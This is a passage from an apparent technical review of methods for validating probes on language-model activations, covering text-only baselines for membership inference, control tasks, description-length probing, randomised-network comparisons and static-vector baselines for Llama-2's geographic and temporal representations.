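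*CheckMIABench* (2026) describes another option for models trained on shuffled data. At any point during training, the texts the model has already processed are members and those it hasn't yet processed are non-members, so only the shuffle determines each text's label. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) also supports random assignment and compares pairs of models at the same training step, which helps account for how difficult each document is.

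In Braun's tests, the text-only baseline classified about 85.5% of WikiMIA texts correctly, averaged over the two classes. Braun's procedure is therefore inconclusive on WikiMIA, whatever the probe's score. On GitHub code and Wikipedia articles from the Pile, the baseline scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, which is about chance, so the held-out split worked for those sources.

### Reading activations before the answer

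A model that has trained on a benchmark question is more likely to answer it correctly. If a probe reads activations after the model has processed both the question and the correct answer, those activations may reflect how much probability the model assigns to that answer. If the questions the model trained on and those it didn't differ slightly in difficulty, the probe can then separate them without detecting any memory of training.

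Even if the two sets are matched for difficulty, a model that trained on one will do better on it, and the probe may detect only this difference in performance. The researcher wanted to explain that difference, so the probe adds no independent evidence. Braun therefore reads activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears. Liu and colleagues had read them after the whole item and a prompt asking whether the statement was correct.

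### Comparing layers instead of scores

The size of the gap between probe and baseline depends on how many features the baseline has, so Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Let $A_\ell$ be its accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $B$ the baseline's accuracy. Give each layer a weight $w_\ell$, with weights that sum to zero. The baseline then cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell(A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell - B\sum_\ell w_\ell = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

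For example, if three layers have accuracies of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the result is 0.05 whether the baseline scored 0.50 or 0.57. The idea is that differences in wording are already available at the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context, while signs of memorisation should appear deeper in the network.

Unfortunately, differences in wording also become easier or harder to decode with depth. Braun measures this effect with a placebo comparison. The researcher takes items that the model has not trained on, splits them into two groups by a surface feature, and probes for the group. Memorisation cannot explain the result, since every item is a non-member. On WikiMIA's non-members, the placebo accuracy varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. The final statistic subtracts the placebo accuracy $P_\ell$ at each layer:

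$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell(A_\ell - P_\ell)$$

The split should make the placebo groups about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the real sets. The method also needs twice as many reference items as suspect items, because half of the reference items serve as the comparison set and the other half supply the placebo.

### Why p = 0.0075 became 0.0745

Braun applied the method to versions of the deliberately contaminated model whose training data included either 7 or 50 copies of each question in a random selection from PIQA, a common-sense benchmark. The text-only baseline was close to chance, at 50.8% to 51.5%, as expected from a random split. For each number of copies, Braun ran the probe once on the question alone and once on the full record. Of the four results, only the one for full records with 7 copies was significant (p = 0.0075) in a permutation test, which refits the probe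 on shuffled labels.

Two findings gave good reason to doubt the positive result. Questions the model had seen 50 times should have left a stronger trace than those seen 7 times, but they gave p-values of 0.210 and 0.080. For the questions seen 7 times, the statistic was positive with the full record and negative with the question alone.

The cause was that the permutation test treated the placebo accuracies as exact, although they came from one of many possible ways to split the reference items. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the correction's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled-label results, so the test had left out the larger source of uncertainty.

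As a rough estimate, if both sources of error are independent and normally distributed, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times the original. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 1.65 leaves 1.47, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Braun added this variation to the permutation test and got 0.0745.

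All four tests on the Pile were also negative. Braun concludes that it is still unclear whether models have a decodable signal of familiarity. The method could miss a weak signal. In simulations, it needed a difference of one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer to detect a signal 80% of the time. It would also miss a signal equally strong at every layer, because the weights cancel anything constant across layers.

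### Pooling weak signals over a whole dataset

A signal too weak to classify a single document reliably can still reveal a difference between large groups of documents. Suppose an attack's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for members and non-members, and its AUROC is 0.55. Members then score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. With 100 texts in each group, the difference in averages would be only about 1.3 standard errors. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about 4 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

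*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to test whether a model trained on a dataset. The method uses a linear model to combine the scores of many attacks, then compares the suspect dataset with one the model did not train on. With 1,000 texts and Pythia-12B, it distinguished the Pile's training and validation sets with p-values always below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but the result suggests that near-chance scores on single documents do not rule out a detectable signal in the whole set.

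Pooling also magnifies confounds, because with enough texts a small difference in style between the two datasets becomes highly statistically significant, just as a small trace of memorisation does. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) lists five cases in which the method falsely indicated that a model had trained on a dataset, four of them with p-values below 0.001. The comparison dataset must therefore be exchangeable with the suspect one, which is often hard for an author or publisher to arrange after the fact.

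### Probes that predict wrong answers

Text-only baselines are equally useful for testing claims about self-knowledge. Researchers have trained probes on a model's activations for a question, before it answers, to predict whether the answer will be wrong. High scores can look like evidence that the model knows what it doesn't know. (Whether a model can recall a fact is a different matter from whether a statement is true.)

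Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a classifier may be able to predict a model's errors from the question alone. If the model is good at science and bad at history, the classifier can predict many errors by identifying the subject. It can also use the question's format, since yes/no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets also contain faulty labels. One accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn from such labels that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong.

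Seo and colleagues measure these shortcuts with the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Let $k$ be 1 if the model under study answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise. A separate text encoder turns the question into a vector $s'$, and a classifier learns to predict $k$ from $s'$. The AQE is that classifier's score on held-out questions. The encoder, sBERT, has only 22.7 million parameters and presumably knows few of the answers. The probe is a classifier with the same architecture, a small neural network, but trained on the model's own activations $s$. The estimate of self-knowledge is the difference:

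$$\text{self-knowledge} \approx \text{AUROC}(s) - \text{AUROC}(s')$$

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and Explain, which asks for a description of a person, place or work. "New topics" means the classifiers were trained on some subjects and tested on others. The last column shows the AQE's improvement over guessing as a share of the probe's.

| Dataset | Probe | Question alone (AQE) | Share explained by the question |
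|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.888 | 0.826 | 84% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 37% |
| Explain, familiar topics | 0.847 | 0.694 | 56% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 64% |

Most of the probe's margin over guessing on ParaRel, where it scores 0.888, thus comes from information available from the question alone. The probe still beats the baseline in all four cases, so the activations probably add some information.

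On ParaRel, the difference between probe and baseline grows from about 0.06 on familiar topics to 0.13 on new ones. Seo and colleagues take such increases as a sign that probes rely more on the model's own state when shortcuts are less useful. But the baseline also falls from 0.826 to 0.576, which raises the probe's largest possible gain from 0.174 to 0.424. The probe achieves 35% of the possible gain on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, so the larger difference may only reflect the lower baseline. On Explain, the difference shrinks from about 0.15 to 0.07.

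The subtraction can also overestimate or underestimate self-knowledge. If sBERT misses a pattern in the questions that the larger model picks up, the method counts that pattern as self-knowledge. A model may well register that it knows little about an obscure person, but if the question also makes it clear that the person is obscure, the AQE attributes the whole signal to the text.

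## Testing how much the probe can learn by itself

A probe that beats its text-only baseline may still get much of its score from its own training. Testing on held-out examples usually exposes memorisation, but not if the same items appear in both the training and held-out sets. In tests of grammar, for instance, the held-out sentences are new, but nearly all their words also occur in the training sentences. A probe that recognises a word and remembers its usual tag will label most test words correctly, even if the model has computed no grammatical information.

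Linear probes can memorise even more examples than they have weights. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) restates a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which gives the chance that a linear classifier with $N$ weights can perfectly fit random yes/no labels on $P$ points, unless the points are arranged unusually:

$$p(N,P) = 2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

The chance is exactly one half when $P = 2N$, so a probe with 3,584 weights and a constant has an even chance of fitting coin-flip labels on 7,170 examples without error.

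### Giving every word a random label

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability directly. For part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, their control task works as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags drawn more often so that the overall frequencies stay similar.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is always an adjective.
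3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings and activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Score it on new sentences and subtract the result from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The model cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can do this only for words in its training set and has to guess the rest. If no test word occurred in the training set, any probe would score at chance on the control, so the score would not measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

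Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account. All scores are percentages.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

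The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so extra memorisation could easily explain its tiny advantage on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped, and accuracy barely fell.

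The control also changed how Hewitt and Liang interpreted a comparison between layers. Several groups had found that layer 1 was slightly better than layer 2 for part-of-speech tagging, and Hewitt and Liang also found that layer 1 was 0.6 points more accurate. But selectivity was 5.4 points higher for layer 2. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can identify words more easily there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may fully explain layer 1's lead, but they do not claim to have shown that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

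A random-tag score of 71.2 shows how much the probe could have memorised, not how much of its real score came from memorisation. There is no agreed pass mark. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) accepted a probe that scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, because the gap was in line with earlier work.

### Control scores also depend on the activations

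Researchers usually attribute the score on a control task to the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption on GPT-2 by running the same control on a copy with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a "prompting" probe, which puts 200 trained vectors in front of the model's input and takes the model's next-token prediction as the tag, without a separate classifier.

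| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden-layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Changing the network lowered the random-tag scores for all three probes, so the control doesn't measure only the probe. The best probe also differs between the two tests. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

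I think the objection is right about what a control score means, but it doesn't make the score useless. A random tag depends only on the word, so the score measures how easily a particular probe can identify words from a particular set of activations and attach labels to them.

That makes selectivity suitable for choosing between ordinary probes on the same activations. It is harder to interpret across layers or models, because both numbers in the subtraction can change. The prompting result is also a special case, because prompting trains vectors that work through the network itself. Random weights therefore probably handicap prompting more than they handicap a separate classifier.

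### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.15 at $p = 0.9$. Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total also includes the bits it takes for him to get it.

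Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The *variational code* adds the cost of describing the probe to the cost of the labels:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the distribution of probe weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on before training, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term grows as $\beta$ moves further from $\alpha$ and becomes narrower.

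The *online code* never sends the probe. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{block } i+1)$$

For example, suppose Alice sends 1,000 yes/no labels, the first 100 at one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, the whole message takes about 237 bits. If the probe learns nothing that carries over, the message takes 1,000 bits. Random word tags take many bits to send because the probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's tag.

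In a test on ELMo's input layer, which has a fixed vector for each word, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the real tags had a shorter description length under the variational code, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random tags. Sending tags with no probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

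However, description length does not settle which ELMo layer is better. The real tags took 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, which favours layer 1. The random tags took 470 and 612, so the gap between real and random tags is wider at layer 2, in agreement with Hewitt and Liang. The description length of the random tags changes with the layer, so Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. A short code also does not rule out confounds, because the code will be short if a text's length predicts its label and is easy to read from the activations.

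### Changing the input instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for another reason. A lookup table that stores each word's tag would solve the control task almost perfectly, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and they recommend the most accurate probe available because a weaker one only underestimates the information in the activations.

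Their alternative keeps the real labels and replaces the activation $R$ with a reduced version $\mathbf{c}(R)$, such as a fixed vector for the word. They call $\mathbf{c}$ a control function. The *gain* is the reduction in uncertainty about the tag $T$ that the full activation provides over the reduced one:

$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. For English parts of speech, it starts at 3.61 bits. Fixed word vectors reduce it to 0.39, and activations from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, reduce it to 0.23. BERT's gain over the word vectors is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain is 0.55 bits, or 12.2%.

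In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation determines the word. The probes must have missed some of the information in the activations, so small positive gains are somewhat suspect too.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that changing the labels and changing the inputs are equivalent if the control is random. Fixed word vectors are not random, since they carry information about words. A probe's gain over a baseline that uses them therefore measures what context adds, which a random-tag control does not measure.

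### Controls for hidden metadata

Random word tags rarely suit hidden metadata because its labels usually apply to whole documents or prompts. Many researchers instead shuffle the labels across examples and retrain the probe. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted a model's evidence into three states with 69% to 91% accuracy across thirteen models. With shuffled labels, their accuracy fell to an average of 33.2%. A shuffled-label score well above chance would have suggested an error in the procedure, such as a leak between training and test data.

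But shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else, including any confound. In the invented example of the company reports, the probe scored 95% because most of the new reports were long. If the team shuffles the years across all the reports, length no longer predicts the label. Accuracy on the control falls to about 50%, and the probe appears to have a selectivity of 45 points.

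If the team instead shuffles the years separately within the long reports and within the short ones, 95% of the long reports are still labeled "new". A probe that uses only length scores 95% on these labels too, so its selectivity is zero. This second control preserves the link between length and label but removes any other link between the reports and their labels, so it measures how accurate a probe can be from length alone.

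*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) also notes that shuffling tests whether a score depends on the labels, but not whether it is free of other confounds. Shuffling can still expose a weak result. A probe for distinguishing two kinds of dementia had an AUROC of 0.670, but with shuffled labels it averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the result was not significant (p = 0.099).

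A probe can also pass this test without showing anything special about the model. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed for whether two countries share a border. The probe was 85.6% accurate with BERT's activations, compared with 51% on shuffled labels. With Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, it was 84.9% accurate, compared with 49% on shuffled labels. Both representations contained the information, so producing it did not require processing context. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but that conclusion is too strong if the control leaves out a plausible confound.

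### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed controls for a specific shortcut. They had two models solve 9,120 questions from 25 tasks step by step. They then copied the activation at each token of the written steps into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation.

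Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by reading the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls:

- *Origin control*: each position gets one random label, the same for every question. To predict it, the probe has to read the position and memorise its label.
- *Within-position control*: the real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer depends on the question.

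| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control better estimates how much position contributed, and it accounts for only 15% of the probe's margin over guessing on Llama and 11% on Qwen. The origin control scores higher, presumably because its labels depend entirely on position, while the real success rate depends on position only loosely.

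Results on some tasks were weaker than the averages. On a task that involves tracking three shuffled objects, Qwen's probe scored 0.802, only 0.091 above the origin control but 0.270 above the within-position control. The probe could have memorised a good deal from position, but this would have helped little in predicting the real labels. On causal judgement questions, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, which was 0.021 below the origin control, so there is no good evidence that the label was decodable on that task.

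Both controls account only for position. If activations at digits recovered the answer more often than activations at other tokens, shuffling within positions would also break the link between token type and recovery, so a probe could gain selectivity just by detecting digits. A text-only baseline trained on the token and its neighbours could test for this.

The same design works for other shortcuts. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), on image generators, shuffles labels within each level of confidence. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), every token in a sequence has a label, such as whether a running count is odd or even. The control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in order, which preserves any pattern that depends on position. The control probes did no better than guessing from position, while most real probes were almost perfect.

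### Keeping whole groups out of training

Controls measure how much a probe could memorise, and splitting the data by group stops memorised details of a group from raising the probe's test score. A group is a set of examples that share something recognisable, such as a person, a document or a prompt template. Each group goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows why this matters for training membership. A probe trained to separate one memorised text from one altered version was 100% accurate on every model, but it had learned only to tell their tokens apart. The paper then trained the probe on all the other texts and tested it on variants of the one left out. This prevents the probe from relying on recognising a particular text, but it could still use a difference that all the pairs share. For example, one altered licence begins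 "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", and a probe might learn to detect similarly odd wording in texts it has never seen.

Leaks between groups can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples. The supplied text conflicts with information stored in the model's weights in only one example of each pair. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both members on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

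When a probe is trained and tested on long sequences, a random split of tokens can leak information from the training set into the test set. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes probes that predict what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state of the random process generating the text. These beliefs change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median R-squared fell only slightly, from 0.986 with a random split to 0.976 on entirely new sequences. But for one slowly changing process, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 0.88 with a random split to 0.74 on new sequences, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on the first part of a sequence and tested on the rest.

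Some probe results change little under stricter tests. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors inserted into worked problems. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same data split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models. Probes trained on four types of error also detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they probably didn't rely on the surface features of one error type. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's activations in the same split and also tested their probes on different tasks. On those tasks, the mean AUROC fell to 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, so part of what the probes had learned was specific to the original task. Both scores were still above those of the within-position controls, which were 0.518 and 0.507.

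Data often have more than one kind of group, such as people and videos. Researchers who predict emotions from brain recordings commonly test on new people who watched the same videos as the people in the training set, so a classifier can recognise the video and recall its emotion. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) leaves some videos out of training and tests on new people watching them. It also tests the same people on videos that were in that reduced training set, so that having less training data cannot explain the drop in accuracy on new videos. A probe for facts about people needs the same two tests, with templates in place of videos, if its held-out names appear in templates from the training set.

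Splitting by group also reduces the number of independent test cases. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), some test sets have about 80 examples, made by putting each of 10 held-out inputs into 8 templates. For an accuracy near 50%, 80 independent examples would give a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. If the probe gets either all 8 versions of each input right or all 8 wrong, there are effectively 10 examples, and the standard error is 16 points.

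## Comparing with untrained networks and fixed word vectors

Besides changing the labels, as control tasks do, researchers can keep the labels and replace the trained model. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how well a probe can do when the model has learned nothing. Static word vectors show how well a probe can do with word associations alone, without context.

### Why untrained networks score well

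An untrained network has random weights, but it still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can memorise labels word by word, as it does in control tasks. These random vectors are easy to tell apart because they are almost perpendicular. In the standard version of BERT, each has 768 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity within about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ of zero. The random layers then apply the same fixed transformation to every vector, so words remain recognisable at the output.

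*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for parts of speech and for supertags. Supertags are more detailed and also specify what a word combines with.

| Network | Parts of speech, layer 1 | Parts of speech, layer 2 | Supertags, layer 1 | Supertags, layer 2 |
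|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Trained to predict words in both directions | 96.1 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Trained to predict neighbouring sentences | 88.6 | 44.3 | 81.0 | 45.3 |
| No network: each word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 89.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

At layer 1, the untrained network beats the most-frequent-label rule by 3.8 points on parts of speech and 13.8 on supertags, so it must preserve more than the identity of each word. Even with random weights, an LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each activation, and Zhang and Bowman could recover some of those neighbours with a probe. Neighbouring words help a probe predict grammatical labels, since a word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective.

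The network trained on neighbouring sentences scored 46 points below the untrained one on parts of speech at layer 2. Training can therefore make a property harder to decode than it is in an untrained network.

The label "untrained" can also be misleading, because parts of the model may have been trained. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, got very good results from an untrained sentence encoder, but its inputs were fastText vectors, which had been trained on a large body of text. Voita and Titov likewise kept ELMo's trained word layer and randomised only the layers above it. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, whereas keeping the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers add anything to them. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tried both on two multilingual models. The random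 versions clearly beat always guessing the most common label but fell far below the trained models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made a still narrower comparison, using a model that lacked only the fine-tuning.

A probe that beats its counterpart on an untrained network may still rely on a confound. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise genres of text, such as code or narrative, from the activations of Mistral-7B. The best probes had F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. Both scores were higher than those of probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights, which the paper took as evidence against spurious correlations. But training can make superficial features easier to decode. Mistral-7B presumably represents brackets and stock phrases more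 clearly than its random copy does, and a genre probe could use either. The comparison supports the claim that training made genre easier to decode, but a text-only baseline is needed to test whether superficial features could explain the scores.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested each location in the brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

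*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, but one that is harder to fix. A correction for multiple tests would have removed the salmon result. It would not remove the result of a probe that really does beat guessing on a network with random weights. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself:

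1. Train and score the probe on the trained network, giving a score $T$.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network with new random weights, and train and score the same kind of probe on each.
3. Count the copies that score at least $T$ and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies scoring at least } T}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but a random network can too, because averaging its activations over a review preserves a good deal about which words the review contains, and words such as "awful" are strong clues.

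The third test used the coordinates of places and Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the copies kept the trained token vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The token vectors alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies. This shows that the difference is reliable, but not that it is large, because the copies' scores varied so little that even a small difference would be many standard deviations.

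Most of what the probe could decode about places was therefore available from a fixed vector for each token, before the model had processed any context.

### Fixed vectors as a baseline

Static word vectors let a researcher run this test without the model. The common sets, Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, give each word a few hundred numbers that summarise which other words occur near it. A word's vector doesn't change with context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a sentence, the researcher averages the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

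Unlike a bag of words, static vectors let a probe handle words it never saw in training. If a probe has learned that "funeral" and "mourning" indicate grief, it will probably also respond to "bereavement", because the three words have similar vectors. Static vectors can therefore expose a difference in vocabulary that a list of keywords would miss.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and fitted ridge regressions to the activation at the last token of each name. On held-out names, the R-squared for coordinates ranged from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. For year of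 death, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. They concluded that the models had learned representations of space and time and had "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also described how a probe could produce such a map even if the model had none. Suppose the activations contain a yes/no feature for each country. The probe can multiply each feature by that country's average latitude and add up the results. This puts every place at the centre of its country, but the geography is in the probe's weights, which were learned from the labels.

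To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from training. The probe tended to place held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. When they left out a whole century of historical figures, the error barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119. They called these results weak evidence that the models had learned the features themselves, because a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain them.

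### The same probes on static vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran these probes on static word vectors, using the same names and the same split into training and test data. Probes on averaged word vectors had an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The words involved are often mundane; for example, places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

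Places or people that share a name get the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, and so for each place or person with an article. These entity vectors are also static, and are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the representations on the names that have an entity vector.

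| Representation | R-squared, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R-squared, year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
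| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R-squared on places and come close to Llama-2-7B's on year of death. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. R-squared depends heavily on a few very large errors, so models with equal scores can differ greatly in typical accuracy.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already matched to the correct entity, which a model has to infer from the name, and the vectors are built from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, rather than as a fair comparison with the models.

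Processing context still adds a lot in the larger model, Llama-2-7B. Averaging its input vectors for a name gave an R-squared of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24. The tiny improvement in Pythia-160m is therefore a poor guide to larger models.

### Knowing the country or knowing the location

How much geography does an R-squared of 0.88 require? Barenholtz compared the probes with an oracle, a predictor that receives the true country of each place and always answers with that country's average coordinates. Such a predictor misses only the variation within countries, so apart from small differences between training and test averages,

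$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance within countries}}{\text{total variance}}$$

An oracle given only the country of each place had an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. An oracle given only the century in which each person died scored 1.00 after rounding. The language models scored lower than both oracles, so imperfect information about countries and centuries could account for all of their R-squared.

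A more direct test is whether the probe orders places correctly within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. Within centuries, the correlation did not exceed 0.12 for any representation in this comparison.

The low correlations for places are partly due to how the probe is fitted. Because 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, local differences barely affect the error that ridge regression minimises. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe. R-squared fell to about zero, as expected, but Llama-2's within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static vectors could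 predict beyond the country reduced these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

Llama-2 therefore encodes more information about local geography than the original probe detected, and averaged word vectors do not account for most of it. Richer associations, such as between a town and its province, might account for it. The same procedure found almost nothing for time, where the correlation within centuries was 0.13 and fell to 0.03.

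### Leaving out continents and periods

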